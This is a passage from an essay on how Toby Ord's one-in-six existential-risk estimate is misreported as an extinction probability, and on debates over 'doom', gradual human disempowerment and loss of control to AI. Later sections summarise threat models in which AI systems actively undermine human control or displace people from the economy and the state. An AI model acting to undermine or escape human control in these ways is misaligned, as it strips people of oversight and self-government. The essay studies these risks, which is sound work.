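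Some of the people who made the change knew the subject well. Robert Wiblin, the research director of 80,000 Hours, told Ord in their interview that his table gave the chance of each danger "causing a human extinction within the next hundred years". Ord replied that the one in six was the chance that humanity would fail to get through the century "with our potential intact", whether through extinction, irrevocable collapse or something similar. Listeners heard this correction within a minute or two, but the introduction on the website still lists "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction" among the topics. An AI-generated abstract of the interview in an online bibliography gives Ord's figure as a one-in-six chance of human extinction.

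The maker of an animated introduction to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a major moral priority, misdescribed Ord's one-in-six figure while trying to clarify it. A commenter had said that the figure was the chance of extinction in this century only, and the maker added a note saying so. A second commenter explained that the figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, and suggested better wording, which the maker used. Another post on the same forum gave Ord's figure as the risk of human extinction, and a reader made the same correction.

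In *Risky Business*, a blog post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative about a seminar Ord gave there, Lacey writes that he sees a "one-sixth chance of human extinction within a century" unless people act to reduce the dangers. Ord's estimate without such action is one in three, and it is for existential catastrophe, not just extinction. Halving the number understates the risk he sees, while replacing existential catastrophe with extinction overstates it, so her sentence might by coincidence be close to what Ord would say about extinction if people did nothing.

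Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economist, now an assistant minister, has probably done the most to spread the extinction version. He quoted the figure in a 2021 book and again in *What's the worst that could happen?*, an article for the Lowy Institute, where he called it the chance of "a species-ending event". Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, reviewed the book in *Serious risks* (Australian Book Review, 2022) and told readers that there was a one-in-six chance of all human life going extinct within a century. In 2023, Stern cited a speech by Leigh in Melbourne as the latest sign of the number's influence.

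Leigh was more specific in a May 2026 lecture on the economics of extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He defined extinction as the complete loss of the species: "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." In the next sentence, he said that Ord "puts the odds of such a catastrophe at 1 in 6". He cites two works for this, one of which is a 2024 talk in which Ord defines existential risk as including extinction "and other ways that humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost". Later in the lecture, Leigh repeats the number as the chance of an "existential catastrophe", without mentioning that this differs from extinction.

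He thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts, but Ord may not have seen the sentence or approved it.

In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), from the same day, Leigh said that "one estimate" puts the chance of human extinction at one in six. He did not name Ord, so listeners would not have known where to check the figure. The news agency AAP, in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, quoted the "No survivors" passage from the lecture together with Ord's odds, accurately reporting what Leigh said and so repeating his mistake.

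Ord has not always been careful either. In Lofthouse (2020), *We're all playing Russian roulette*, an interview for Oxford's alumni website, he put the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about one in six and added, "There is a very appreciable chance that this is the end." Many readers would take that to mean extinction. Later in the interview, he does define existential risk as either the death of the entire population or an unrecoverable collapse.

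Ord also discussed the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the odds of civilisation collapsing this century at one in two. Ord objected that Rees was counting collapses from which people might recover, and said "We're estimating different things." But he then said that Rees would put the chance of *extinction* below one in six, and so compared an extinction estimate with Ord's own broader one.

Other outlets reported the figure correctly. AlterNet kept Ord's term and noted that the total includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* also reported a one-in-six chance of "an existential catastrophe". It described existential risks as catastrophes that could threaten the future of humanity, which is accurate, but a newcomer might not realize from this that people could survive one. The correct wording is only slightly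 longer than the wrong one, so lack of space is a weak justification for the error.

### The argument for equivocation

To show that a speaker who uses the one in six is equivocating, a critic needs three premises:

1. Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive.
2. The audience takes it as the chance that everyone dies.
3. The speaker's call to action relies on the audience taking it that way.

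The first premise is clearly true. Ord states it in his definition, the table includes dystopia, and he corrected Wiblin when the subject came up. In 2024 he said that none of the individual risks had changed very much, and he was still presenting them as existential risks.

The conversions are evidence for the second premise, because the people who made them were part of Ord's audience before they passed the figure on.

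| Case | Who made the change | Premises it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin and colleagues | An advocate | Second; Ord's reply supports the first |
| The animated video and the forum post | Advocates | Second |
| Lacey | An intern at an advocacy organisation | Second |
| Chivers | A journalist | Second |
| The New York Review of Books | A reviewer | Second |
| Stern's article | An academic writing for the public | Second |
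| Leigh's article, lecture and interview | A politician and advocate | Second, and in the article the third |
| Lofthouse | Ord himself, speaking loosely | Second, weakly |

Some of these people may have understood the difference and used "extinction" as shorthand. Wiblin almost certainly did. But the maker of the video seems to have made an honest mistake, and Stern gives no sign of noticing that the two terms differ.

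The third premise has much less evidence. Ord argues for action because humanity could lose a vast future, and it would also lose most of that future in a permanent dystopia. He would not have to withdraw this argument if his readers learned that part of the one-in-six estimate covers dystopia.

The calculation in The New York Review of Books still holds after the change for the same reason. The reviewer supposes that each century of civilisation has a value V and that the risk stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect to last another six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. If people could permanently halve the risk, that future would be worth 12V. These sums are nearly the same whether a catastrophe kills everyone or leaves people living in centuries that are worth next to nothing. The reviewer's wording shifts from one meaning to the other, but the argument does not depend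 on that shift.

Leigh's article for the Lowy Institute does need it. He compares the one in six to playing Russian roulette once a century and works out what happens if humanity keeps playing for a thousand years:

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

Leigh concludes that there is a five-in-six chance that "humans never make it to the year 3000". His arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance of at least one existential catastrophe. If, purely for illustration, half of each century's risk is extinction and the survivors of any other catastrophe are still around in 3000, the chance that humans don't make it is about 42%. Leigh's conclusion follows only if every existential catastrophe kills everyone, so this is equivocation in the strict sense, though it looks unintentional.

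His 2026 lecture is harder to judge. He measures social welfare as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where u(c_t) is the benefit people get from what they consume at time t, ρ is the rate at which the future is discounted, and E means that the result is an average over possible futures. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a permanent dystopia S_t would stay at 1 and the loss would have to show up as miserable lives, that is, as a low u. But Leigh never puts Ord's number into this equation, and he allows that a catastrophe might count if it "permanently forecloses recovery".

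One part of the lecture does depend on people dying. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who argues that heavy spending to reduce the danger from AI can be worthwhile even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Jones bases this on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, so his reasoning wouldn't apply directly to a dystopia that everyone now alive survives. However, Leigh does not use the one-in-six figure in Jones's calculation, and says that a modest probability of catastrophe is enough. The inflated figure therefore makes the lecture more alarming, but its conclusions don't depend on it.

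Stern suspects that the figure is persuasive in itself. One in a hundred might feel small enough to ignore, he writes, and one in three might cause panic or sound like raving, whereas one in six has about the right psychological impact. But Ord told Wiblin that in some sense "the headline figure should be one in three", which he would hardly have said if he had picked one in six for its effect.

A defender of Leigh might also argue that the change of wording matters little, because it inflates the figure by less than the factor of three by which Ord says each estimate could be wrong. But Ord's estimates could be too high or too low, while reporting the whole figure as extinction only raises it. A reader who knows the margin of error still can't correct for that inflation.

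### A similar mistake in 2016

Four years before Ord's book came out, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, had to correct a different claim about extinction. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, describes the correction in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The group's report on global catastrophes said that the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". The report repeated this in large type on a page of its own, and added that if the estimate was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

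Nicholas Stern had assumed 0.1% in a model so that he could discuss how much weight to give future generations, and had not estimated the figure. The Atlantic built an article around the comparison, under the headline "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". After a Tumblr blogger traced the number to its source, the Global Priorities Project publicly admitted the mistake and got The Atlantic to change its text. The magazine's correction introduced a new error by giving the assumption as .01 instead of 0.1%.

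Nicholas Stern's number was about extinction from the start, and the mistake was to treat his assumption as a finding. Ord's number is a real, though subjective, estimate that people have misdescribed by changing what it is an estimate of. Both errors spread in much the same way, as people repeated the numbers without the explanations published with them. The Global Priorities Project had explained elsewhere in its report that nobody can estimate extinction risk robustly, and Ord had defined his terms in the book.

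Sandman blames the Global Priorities Project more than the journalist, who probably never noticed the difference between a suggestion and an estimate. He also gives the group credit for correcting the error, which it did within two weeks of the article. Corrections to the one-in-six figure have been more scattered, mostly replies on a forum and Ord's answer to Wiblin. Leigh was still giving the figure as the odds of extinction six years after the book came out.

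Sandman thought the 2016 error did little damage to the group's main point, which was that people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and should do the same for unlikely catastrophes. Ord said something similar about his own estimates, telling Wiblin and colleagues that people should do much the same about AI whether the risk is 2% or 10%. If he is right, people who present the one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction may still be recommending sensible precautions, but they misinform the public about what Ord believes.

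## The view that "extinction" is a fair simplification

If people should take much the same precautions whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or leave survivors with a permanently ruined future, it may not matter much which outcome a warning mentions. A campaigner could then use "extinction" to cover collapse and permanent dystopia as well.

### Reasons to let extinction stand for the rest

When Andy Fitch asked Ord for examples of existential catastrophes that would not wipe out the species, Ord started with human extinction, which he called the "most striking and most graspable" form of existential risk. He then described two others: a ruined planet on which people could never again be more than foragers, and "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the globe and nobody can escape it. Extinction needs no such description, because everyone already knows what it means for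 a species to die out.

The technical term also misleads lay readers, because "existential" brings extinction to mind. A speaker who says "existential risk" to a general audience is accurate, but many listeners will probably think of extinction anyway and be no better informed than if she had said "extinction."

Ord told EA Global that he groups these outcomes together because humanity must not let even one of them happen, so it has to act beforehand and can't learn to avoid them by trial and error. A government that accepted this argument about extinction would have to accept it about a permanent dictatorship too.

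The shorthand costs least for people who think that permanently losing humanity's potential is about as bad as dying out. Let L be the loss from extinction, and let r be the loss from a catastrophe that people survive, as a fraction of L. Then

expected loss = P(extinction) × L + P(survivable catastrophe) × r × L

Suppose that Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe divides equally between extinction and non-extinction catastrophes. Let L be the loss from extinction, and r the ratio of the loss from a non-extinction catastrophe to L. If r is 1, the expected loss is L/6, the same as if the whole figure were extinction. Under the stricter of the two thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable, an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe only if r is above 0.9. Calling the whole figure extinction would then overstate the expected loss by about 5% at most. If r were 0.5, it would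 overstate the loss by a third. If the surviving generations would be so miserable that r is above 1, it would understate the loss.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has another reason for preferring the word. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, by the blogger jbkjr, reports that Critch thinks people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is, but could argue for a long time about which other futures are as bad. He uses "extinction" only in its literal sense, though, and calls the other outcomes "societal-scale risks". His argument is a good reason to make extinction the subject of a warning, but it doesn't support using the word for anything else.

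Critch also writes that researchers who worried about extinction once used "AI safety" as shorthand for it, because extinction was hard to bring up. By 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", although preventing car crashes is clearly a matter of safety.

### Loose talk

People constantly say things that aren't strictly true, and their listeners rarely mind. *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn, 1999) argues that if Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. How close a statement has to be depends on what the listeners need to know. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough if a few insomniacs are awake at home. If the listeners are waiting to attack the town, the same sentence is disastrous when just as few people are awake but they are the lookouts.

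Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that hearers accept a strictly false approximation as long as the conclusions they bother to draw from it are true. A couple planning a cycling holiday who hear that Holland is flat will correctly conclude that they won't face mountain roads, but not that Holland has no hills at all. "The lecture starts at five" is good enough for a student who wondered whether it was five or six, but not for a technician who has to broadcast it live.

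Loose talk isn't always a matter of degree. Someone with a cold who asks for a Kleenex will take any brand of tissue, though, as Wilson and Sperber point out, no other brand is *nearly* a Kleenex. "Extinction" would be loose in the same way if a speaker used it, as the best-known member of a category, to bring the whole category to mind.

They also notice that listeners often tolerate error in only one direction. A lecture announced for five can start at five past without annoying anyone, but not at five to, because people would miss the beginning. Using "extinction" for a broader estimate also errs in one direction, almost always making extinction sound more likely than the forecaster thinks.

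### The substitution test

A reader can test a simplification such as "extinction" by replacing it with the full description of what the speaker has in mind. The shorthand misleads if the hearer would draw a different conclusion from the full version. A difference in truth is not enough by itself to make it misleading, since "Holland is flat" is false and its careful paraphrase is true.

"Reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority" is a fair simplification of "Reducing the risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia should be a priority." Anyone who accepts the short sentence has little reason to reject the long one, which covers the same danger and some others. A minister who believed either would conclude that the government should put people and money into the problem.

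"Extinction" is adequate for arguing that the problem deserves attention, but a minister choosing between policies needs the longer list of outcomes. A well-stocked bunker might save the species from a plague but would not prevent a global dictatorship. A world government strong enough to stop anyone building dangerous AI might itself become a dictatorship.

The sentence "There is a one in six chance of extinction" misreports Ord's estimate, but it would be correct if the full description replaced "extinction". Whether the difference matters depends on what the hearer concludes. If she concludes that humanity should spend far more on prevention, she would probably have concluded the same from the long version. But the shorthand fails for a general audience, because the most obvious thing to learn from the sentence is the chance of extinction, and the hearer would get that wrong. She would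 also go wrong if she used the number to work out how long the species is likely to last, as Leigh did in his article for the Lowy Institute.

**"You have a one in six chance of being killed."** Once Ord's full description replaces "being killed", the sentence is about humanity and no longer about the hearer. To get from his figure to her own risk, she would need to know the extinction share and how much of the century she will live to see. Suppose that half the risk is extinction, that it is spread evenly over the hundred years, and that she is 40 and would otherwise live another 45:

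1/6 × 1/2 × 45/100 = 0.0375

That is about 1 in 27. It isn't her whole risk of being killed by these dangers, because a collapse would also kill many people, and so would disasters from which humanity recovered, which Ord's figure excludes. The true number could be well above or below that. But the shorthand fails on both counts, and anyone who heard "one in six" and changed her plans for children or a pension would not be acting on anything Ord estimated.

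### Being effective and being honest

A campaigner might accept all this and still think that a slightly wrong number is worth it if people pay attention. Climate scientists faced the same temptation in the hot summer of 1988, when American news media linked the heat to the greenhouse effect with hardly any science in their stories. *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988) describes a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method required Schneider to give every caveat, but he also wanted to reduce the harm from climate change, which meant reaching the public through twenty-second television spots that had no room for caveats.

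A year later he told *Discover* magazine that scientists who want media coverage have to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, and that each must find the right balance between being effective and being honest. His critics often quoted this without the next sentence, "I hope that means being both." One of them, Julian Simon, falsely claimed that he had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth".

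In his reply to Simon, Schneider (1996) repeated the two remedies that his critics had left out. He said scientists should look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and should write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. His own metaphor was that greenhouse gases load the climatic dice. It takes a few seconds to say, and the listener can see that one hot summer doesn't prove the dice are loaded.

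Ord's comparison with Russian roulette conveys the odds and the recklessness, but people who lose at Russian roulette die, so it encourages readers to equate existential catastrophe with extinction, which his definition rules out. His phrase for an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world in chains", is just as easy to picture. *The Precipice* contains the necessary caveats, but they didn't help Leigh's radio audience, who never heard Ord's name.

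*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul 2021) names ways that speakers can mislead without meaning to. A health official who wrongly announces that Covid rates are falling, because he heard it somewhere, commits a negligent falsehood. If he truthfully says that *confirmed* rates are falling but doesn't consider that people may not know about a shortage of tests, he negligently misleads them. A bartender who tells a friend the same unchecked rumour may not be negligent, because nobody relies on him to check it. By this standard, a forum user who presents Ord's figure as the chance of extinction has done little wrong, while a minister who does so on the radio has probably committed a negligent falsehood.

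The category of negligent misleading is awkward for critics of the shorthand, because both "extinction" and "existential" can mislead without an explanation. A speaker who announces a one in six chance of "existential catastrophe" without explaining the term has reported Ord correctly, but if Ord is right about how people hear the word, she is likely to mislead them. The truth of her words is not much of an excuse. Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, except in very special contexts, someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. If Saul is right, a campaigner who *wants* her audience to hear "extinction" gains no moral credit by saying "existential".

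The philosopher Stephen John goes furthest toward supporting the campaigner. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest or open. Figdor (2023), who disagrees with him, explains the idea in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. The public may take an honest admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, and a falsely precise climate estimate might leave them with truer beliefs than a properly hedged one. Such a statement would "well-lead" rather than mislead them. A campaigner could argue that "extinction" likewise brings people closer to the truth about AI than a lecture on humanity's potential would.

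In *Scientific deceit*, however, John (2018) sets a limit at what he calls "wishful speaking", which is making a claim that falls short of the relevant standards of evidence because of the good that will come of people believing it. In his example, an epidemiologist calls a vaccine safe without enough evidence because more parents will then vaccinate their children. Honest mistakes don't count, so most people who misreported Ord's figure are probably not guilty of wishful speaking. The term would apply to someone who knew what the figure covered and said "extinction" because it would persuade more voters.

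John's case against sincerity also doesn't apply well to estimates like Ord's. He thinks a scientist's private beliefs don't matter because her field has public standards for what she may assert. A geologist who is a creationist can properly report the age of a rock without believing it. But no scientific field has established that the risk is one in six. The number is Ord's own judgement, and a speaker who attributes it to him is accurate only if she reports what he judged.

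Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, objects that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it, and that it does most damage where people already distrust the experts. This objection applies more to the number than to the slogan. A campaigner can say openly, "I talk about extinction for short, but I'm also worried about permanent dictatorship", without weakening her call for action. But if she announces a one in six chance of extinction and then admits that some unknown part of it isn't extinction, she has withdrawn her claim.

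Some philosophers would allow her to keep quiet. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, distinguishes transparent simplifications, which the speaker labels as such, from those whose falsity she conceals, and argues that even the second kind can be permissible when they teach the public something urgent. One of his examples is a model that shows the whole Earth in a single colour for its average temperature, which misrepresents nearly every region but makes the rise in the average easy to see. That model gets the average right, but "a one in six chance of extinction" misstates the only quantity it presents, so it has no comparable benefit.

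### A number, a value judgement and a few more words

A defender could reply that people don't take numbers so literally. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, observes that a speaker does nothing wrong by saying five hundred people attended a rally when she knows it was 489. Wilson and Sperber describe experiments in which strangers asked passers-by for the time. Many passers-by rounded to the nearest five minutes unless a more exact answer seemed useful, including people with digital watches, for whom rounding was extra work. Presumably nobody takes "one in six" to mean exactly 16.7% either.

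But rounding changes only the number, not what is being counted. If 250 of the people at the rally were police officers, "five hundred protesters" would be a bad description, even if nobody minded leaving out the other eleven. A slogan can't go wrong in this way because it gives the hearer no quantity to remember.

Critics also object to the value judgement behind the shorthand. Someone who says "extinction" because she thinks permanent disempowerment would be just as bad has judged that r is about 1, but she hasn't told her audience so. Many of them might much prefer living under AI systems that treat people decently to being dead. Schneider urged scientists to tell audiences that what to do is a value choice, separate from what can happen and how likely it is. Counting disempowerment as extinction mixes a value judgement into the probability estimate.

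The defender can answer that "existential catastrophe" also contains a hidden judgment, since somebody has to decide that a future has lost nearly all its worth before it counts as one. That is true, but a listener can ask what an unfamiliar phrase covers, and hardly anyone would think to ask that about "extinction".

Replacing "extinction" with "extinction or permanent loss of control" would have lengthened the 2023 statement only from 22 words to 27. There is a decent argument against adding even five words to a joint statement. Hendrycks wanted to give signatories as little as possible to object to, and some people who fear extinction might have found "loss of control" too vague to sign. An individual speaker quoting Ord has no signatories to satisfy. At EA Global in 2018, Ord spoke of a one in six chance "that we don't make it through this century", which was fine for an audience that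 had just heard him define existential risk. His correction to Wiblin, "with our potential intact", takes only four words.

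## The view that extinction language leaves out too much

A forecaster who gives only her probability that everyone dies may lead her audience to underestimate how worried she is, even though she isn't exaggerating. Suppose she puts extinction from AI at 5%, and gives another 45% to futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. If she mentions only the 5%, a listener who takes it as her estimate of the whole danger will be too low by a factor of ten.

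### Low odds of doom, high odds of disempowerment

Vladimir Nesov, a long-time participant in online debates about AI risk, made a similar complaint about the word "doom" in July 2025. He started from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which humanity can lose its potential without anyone dying. In his example, AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the 4 billion or so galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. Many people wouldn't call that doom, because humans could live on comfortably, but humanity would have lost nearly everything it might have had.

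A forecaster who reserves "doom" for the very worst outcomes can therefore call it unlikely while expecting humanity to lose most of its future. Nesov thought that a 20% chance of doom was perfectly compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. The difference of 70 to 78 percentage points would be mostly permanent disempowerment. As long as every outcome that counts as doom is also an existential catastrophe,

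P(existential catastrophe) ≥ P(doom)

so a low p(doom) sets a minimum for the broader probability but no maximum.

Nesov suspected that a low p(doom) often serves as the "motte" for a "bailey" of low existential risk. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after a type of medieval castle, in which the bailey was a desirable but poorly defended courtyard and the motte was a fortified mound to retreat to. In an argument, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a more modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. For example, an AI executive might reassure the public that AI is unlikely to ruin humanity's future, but defend only the claim that it is unlikely to kill everyone. Equivocating between these claims makes the danger look smaller.

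The only person Nesov named was Ben Mann of Anthropic, who had told an interviewer that he put existential risk at 0–10%. Nesov thought this a relatively unusual claim if Mann meant Bostrom's concept and not just extinction. But he did not show that Mann meant only extinction, or that Mann had switched between the two meanings. He showed how the ambiguity could mislead people, which is a good reason to avoid it, but he had little evidence that anyone was exploiting it.

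Nesov noticed that pessimists can also exploit the ambiguity of "doom". Someone who announces a very high p(doom) might be counting moderate disempowerment as doom, while privately putting the chance of extinction at only around 50%.

A reader objected that it was absurd to lump together the loss of resources nobody has yet and the violent death of everyone alive. The reader argued that most people judge a possible future against what they have now, and that when they include disempowerment in "doom" they imagine something nightmarish, or at best a world of overzealous robot caretakers. Nesov agreed that "doom" rarely includes slight disempowerment and that his post had made the word sound more ambiguous on this point than it is. But he considered the loss of everything beyond the Solar System severe, and an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense whatever people call it.

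The same reader thought that an AI that took most of the universe and still spared humanity would be "threading an incredibly fine needle", so there was little point in having a word for that outcome. Nesov replied that the meaning of a word shouldn't depend on the speaker's forecast. This seems right, because people without a common name for an outcome can't find out that they disagree about how likely it is.

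Nesov's 90–98% estimate for existential catastrophe is easier to dispute, because it depends on a value judgement as well as a forecast. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which another reader pointed out includes AI systems built by humans. If those systems filled the galaxies with a splendid civilisation, humanity's confinement to the Solar System might not be an existential catastrophe. One participant thought that AI systems would probably look after the wider universe better than people would, and so worried about doom but hardly at all about existential risk. Someone with that view could accept Nesov's forecast of who gets the galaxies and still put the probability of existential catastrophe far below 90%.

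Nesov recommended dropping "doom" and saying explicitly how likely permanent disempowerment is. A forecaster could also give separate figures for extinction and existential catastrophe, so that listeners can see the gap between them. Nesov thought a single figure was clear only if it was very high for extinction or very low for existential catastrophe, because either would leave little room for disempowerment.

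### Losing influence without an attack

People who don't care about distant galaxies might still care a lot about whether humans run their own affairs on Earth. In *Position*, the conference version of "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of those affairs without any AI system attacking them. Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement about extinction, is a co-author.

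The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI systems could do all of this, that reason to serve human interests would disappear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of the idea, describes how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in each area:

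1. **The economy.** AI systems become more capable than human experts and replace them. People lose their jobs, then their part in economic decisions, and finally their economic relevance.
2. **Culture.** AI-generated material floods in and changes how culture evolves. Some of it may manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses.
3. **The state.** AI takes over more and more of the work of government. The resulting bureaucracy is effective, but citizens no longer have a way to take part in it or hold it to account.

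Each of these changes makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need people can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and people who have grown used to AI in their culture will resist it less at work and in government. Where institutions already reward something that people don't want, AI systems may pursue it more aggressively than human employees did. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, leading to "an existential catastrophe through the permanent disempowerment of humanity".

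A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to worry about a general strike, because a strike stops both production and revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the work, including the policing, a strike does the government little harm. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each department may have automated its work only to save money. Anyone watching for an AI that wanted to kill people would have seen nothing wrong.

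Jedlička's main objection is that the people in this story hardly resist. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and never feedback that would slow it down, such as political opposition. He has the same complaint about a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other smaller harms build up until society collapses permanently. Jedlička considers both accounts too technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic and carries society along. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

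This is a good reason to doubt that events would go as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who lost their livelihoods to AI would surely protest, and governments that still depended on them would have to listen. But the protests would need to come early, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account people gradually lose the means of making anyone listen. A movement that formed after machines had taken over most of the work would have much less power than twentieth-century trade unions had. Jedlička himself thinks that conflict over AI could cause a social upheaval before the most advanced systems arrive.

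He also argues that people's response to AI will depend on how they interpret it. A bank with sound finances can fail because its customers believe it is about to. If interpretation is that important, the wording of public warnings could affect whether people resist in time. People who have only heard that AI might exterminate them could easily take a decade without an attack as proof that the warnings were wrong, even though they had been losing influence throughout.

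Participants in another online discussion disagreed about whether to treat gradual disempowerment as separate from extinction. One compared making AI safe to an exam in which a pass means that humanity survives and an A means that it flourishes. This participant thought a pass had become more likely over the previous year, guessed that 1–5% of the effort went into questions that only affected whether humanity got an A, and suggested raising that to 5–20%. Another replied that if people got those questions wrong, everyone would still die, "but maybe a bit more slowly". If the second participant is right, a warning about extinction already covers gradual disempowerment, because it ends in extinction. If the first is right, people who think only about extinction will do too little to help humanity flourish.

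### Whose survival "extinction" refers to

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, objects to extinction language for a different reason. In Torres's view, the public hears a warning about extinction as a wish to keep humans alive, while some of the people giving the warning would be content to see humans replaced. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, published less than two weeks after the 2023 statement, distinguishes three meanings of the word:

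- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose people use genetic engineering to create a more advanced species, and the last ordinary humans then die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, and it isn't normative extinction if the new species has everything that matters. Now suppose a badly designed AI kills everyone to make as many paperclips as possible. This is terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, since the AI is a successor of sorts.

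Torres thinks most people hear "extinction" in the terminal sense. Torres argues that many prominent people who warn about AI care only about the other two senses. Torres places these people in the "TESCREAL bundle", a term that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres supports this with quotations. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any "transformative change of human biological nature" might itself be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Derek Shiller made what he called a speculative argument that people should "engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully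 concluded that humanity was "in its last century" and suggested how to "help the process along". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution".

These quotations vary a lot in how well they support the charge. Shiller, Moravec and Page do seem willing to see humans replaced, but Torres does not quote any of them warning the public about extinction from AI. Page worried instead that "AI paranoia" would delay a digital utopia. Ord and Bostrom have warned the public, but what they wrote is milder. Ord goes on to say that reaching humanity's full potential would probably involve "us being transformed", which suggests that people would change rather than die so that something else could take over. Bostrom objects to closing off the possibility of change, and he would be satisfied with a world in which some people changed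 and others stayed as they were.

Ord had also partly answered the charge in 2018, when he said that AI successors were more likely to pursue something trivial than to be humanity's "mind children". Torres accepts that the people under criticism would see the paperclip AI as a catastrophe, because the future it created would contain nothing of value. Ord and a listener who simply doesn't want to be killed therefore have the same reason to support work on preventing such an AI, even if they care about different losses.

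For Bostrom and Greaves, it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if an AI that deserved to inherit the world replaced humanity, but many members of the public would be appalled. Torres is right that "extinction" hides this disagreement, but "existential catastrophe" would hide it even more, because the term excludes any future in which worthy successors replace humanity.

Torres acknowledges that not everyone who signed the 2023 statement shares this worldview, but claims that the worldview was the main motivation for it. Krueger's account of how he came to initiate the statement doesn't fit that claim very well, since he feared an AI that would take the resources people need to live.

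### How public wording changed in 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a successor to the one-sentence warning of 2023. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" for lifting the ban and broad scientific agreement that development will be done "safely and controllably". The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the 2023 warning.

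The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions extinction and disempowerment only in the paragraph of context that accompanies that sentence. The paragraph lists concerns about "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", then risks to national security, and finally "even potential human extinction".

Someone who thought AI could not cause extinction could sign this statement and stand by it, perhaps because they wanted the ban to protect their job or civil liberties. Schneier, by contrast, signed the 2023 statement and then had to disown it. The broader list of dangers therefore makes it easier to build a coalition, but makes a signature weaker evidence that the signatory fears extinction. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence for several reasons may be willing to accept that drawback.

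The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to guide, also covers outcomes other than extinction. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It reports that some experts give credence to "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of ...", while others find them implausible. It gives no probability for marginalisation or extinction.

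The word "marginalisation" comes from a section about AI systems that actively undermine human control, though it might sound like a reference to gradual disempowerment. A footnote in that section sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which widespread adoption of AI "undermines human control through over-reliance on AI for decision-making" or for other important functions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* returns to a similar idea in its discussion of personal autonomy, where it mentions that individual losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems. It calls this "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to detect or measure it. Kulveit and colleagues had named the danger in the title of their paper, but the governments' scientific advisers evidently thought the evidence supported only a few sentences about it.

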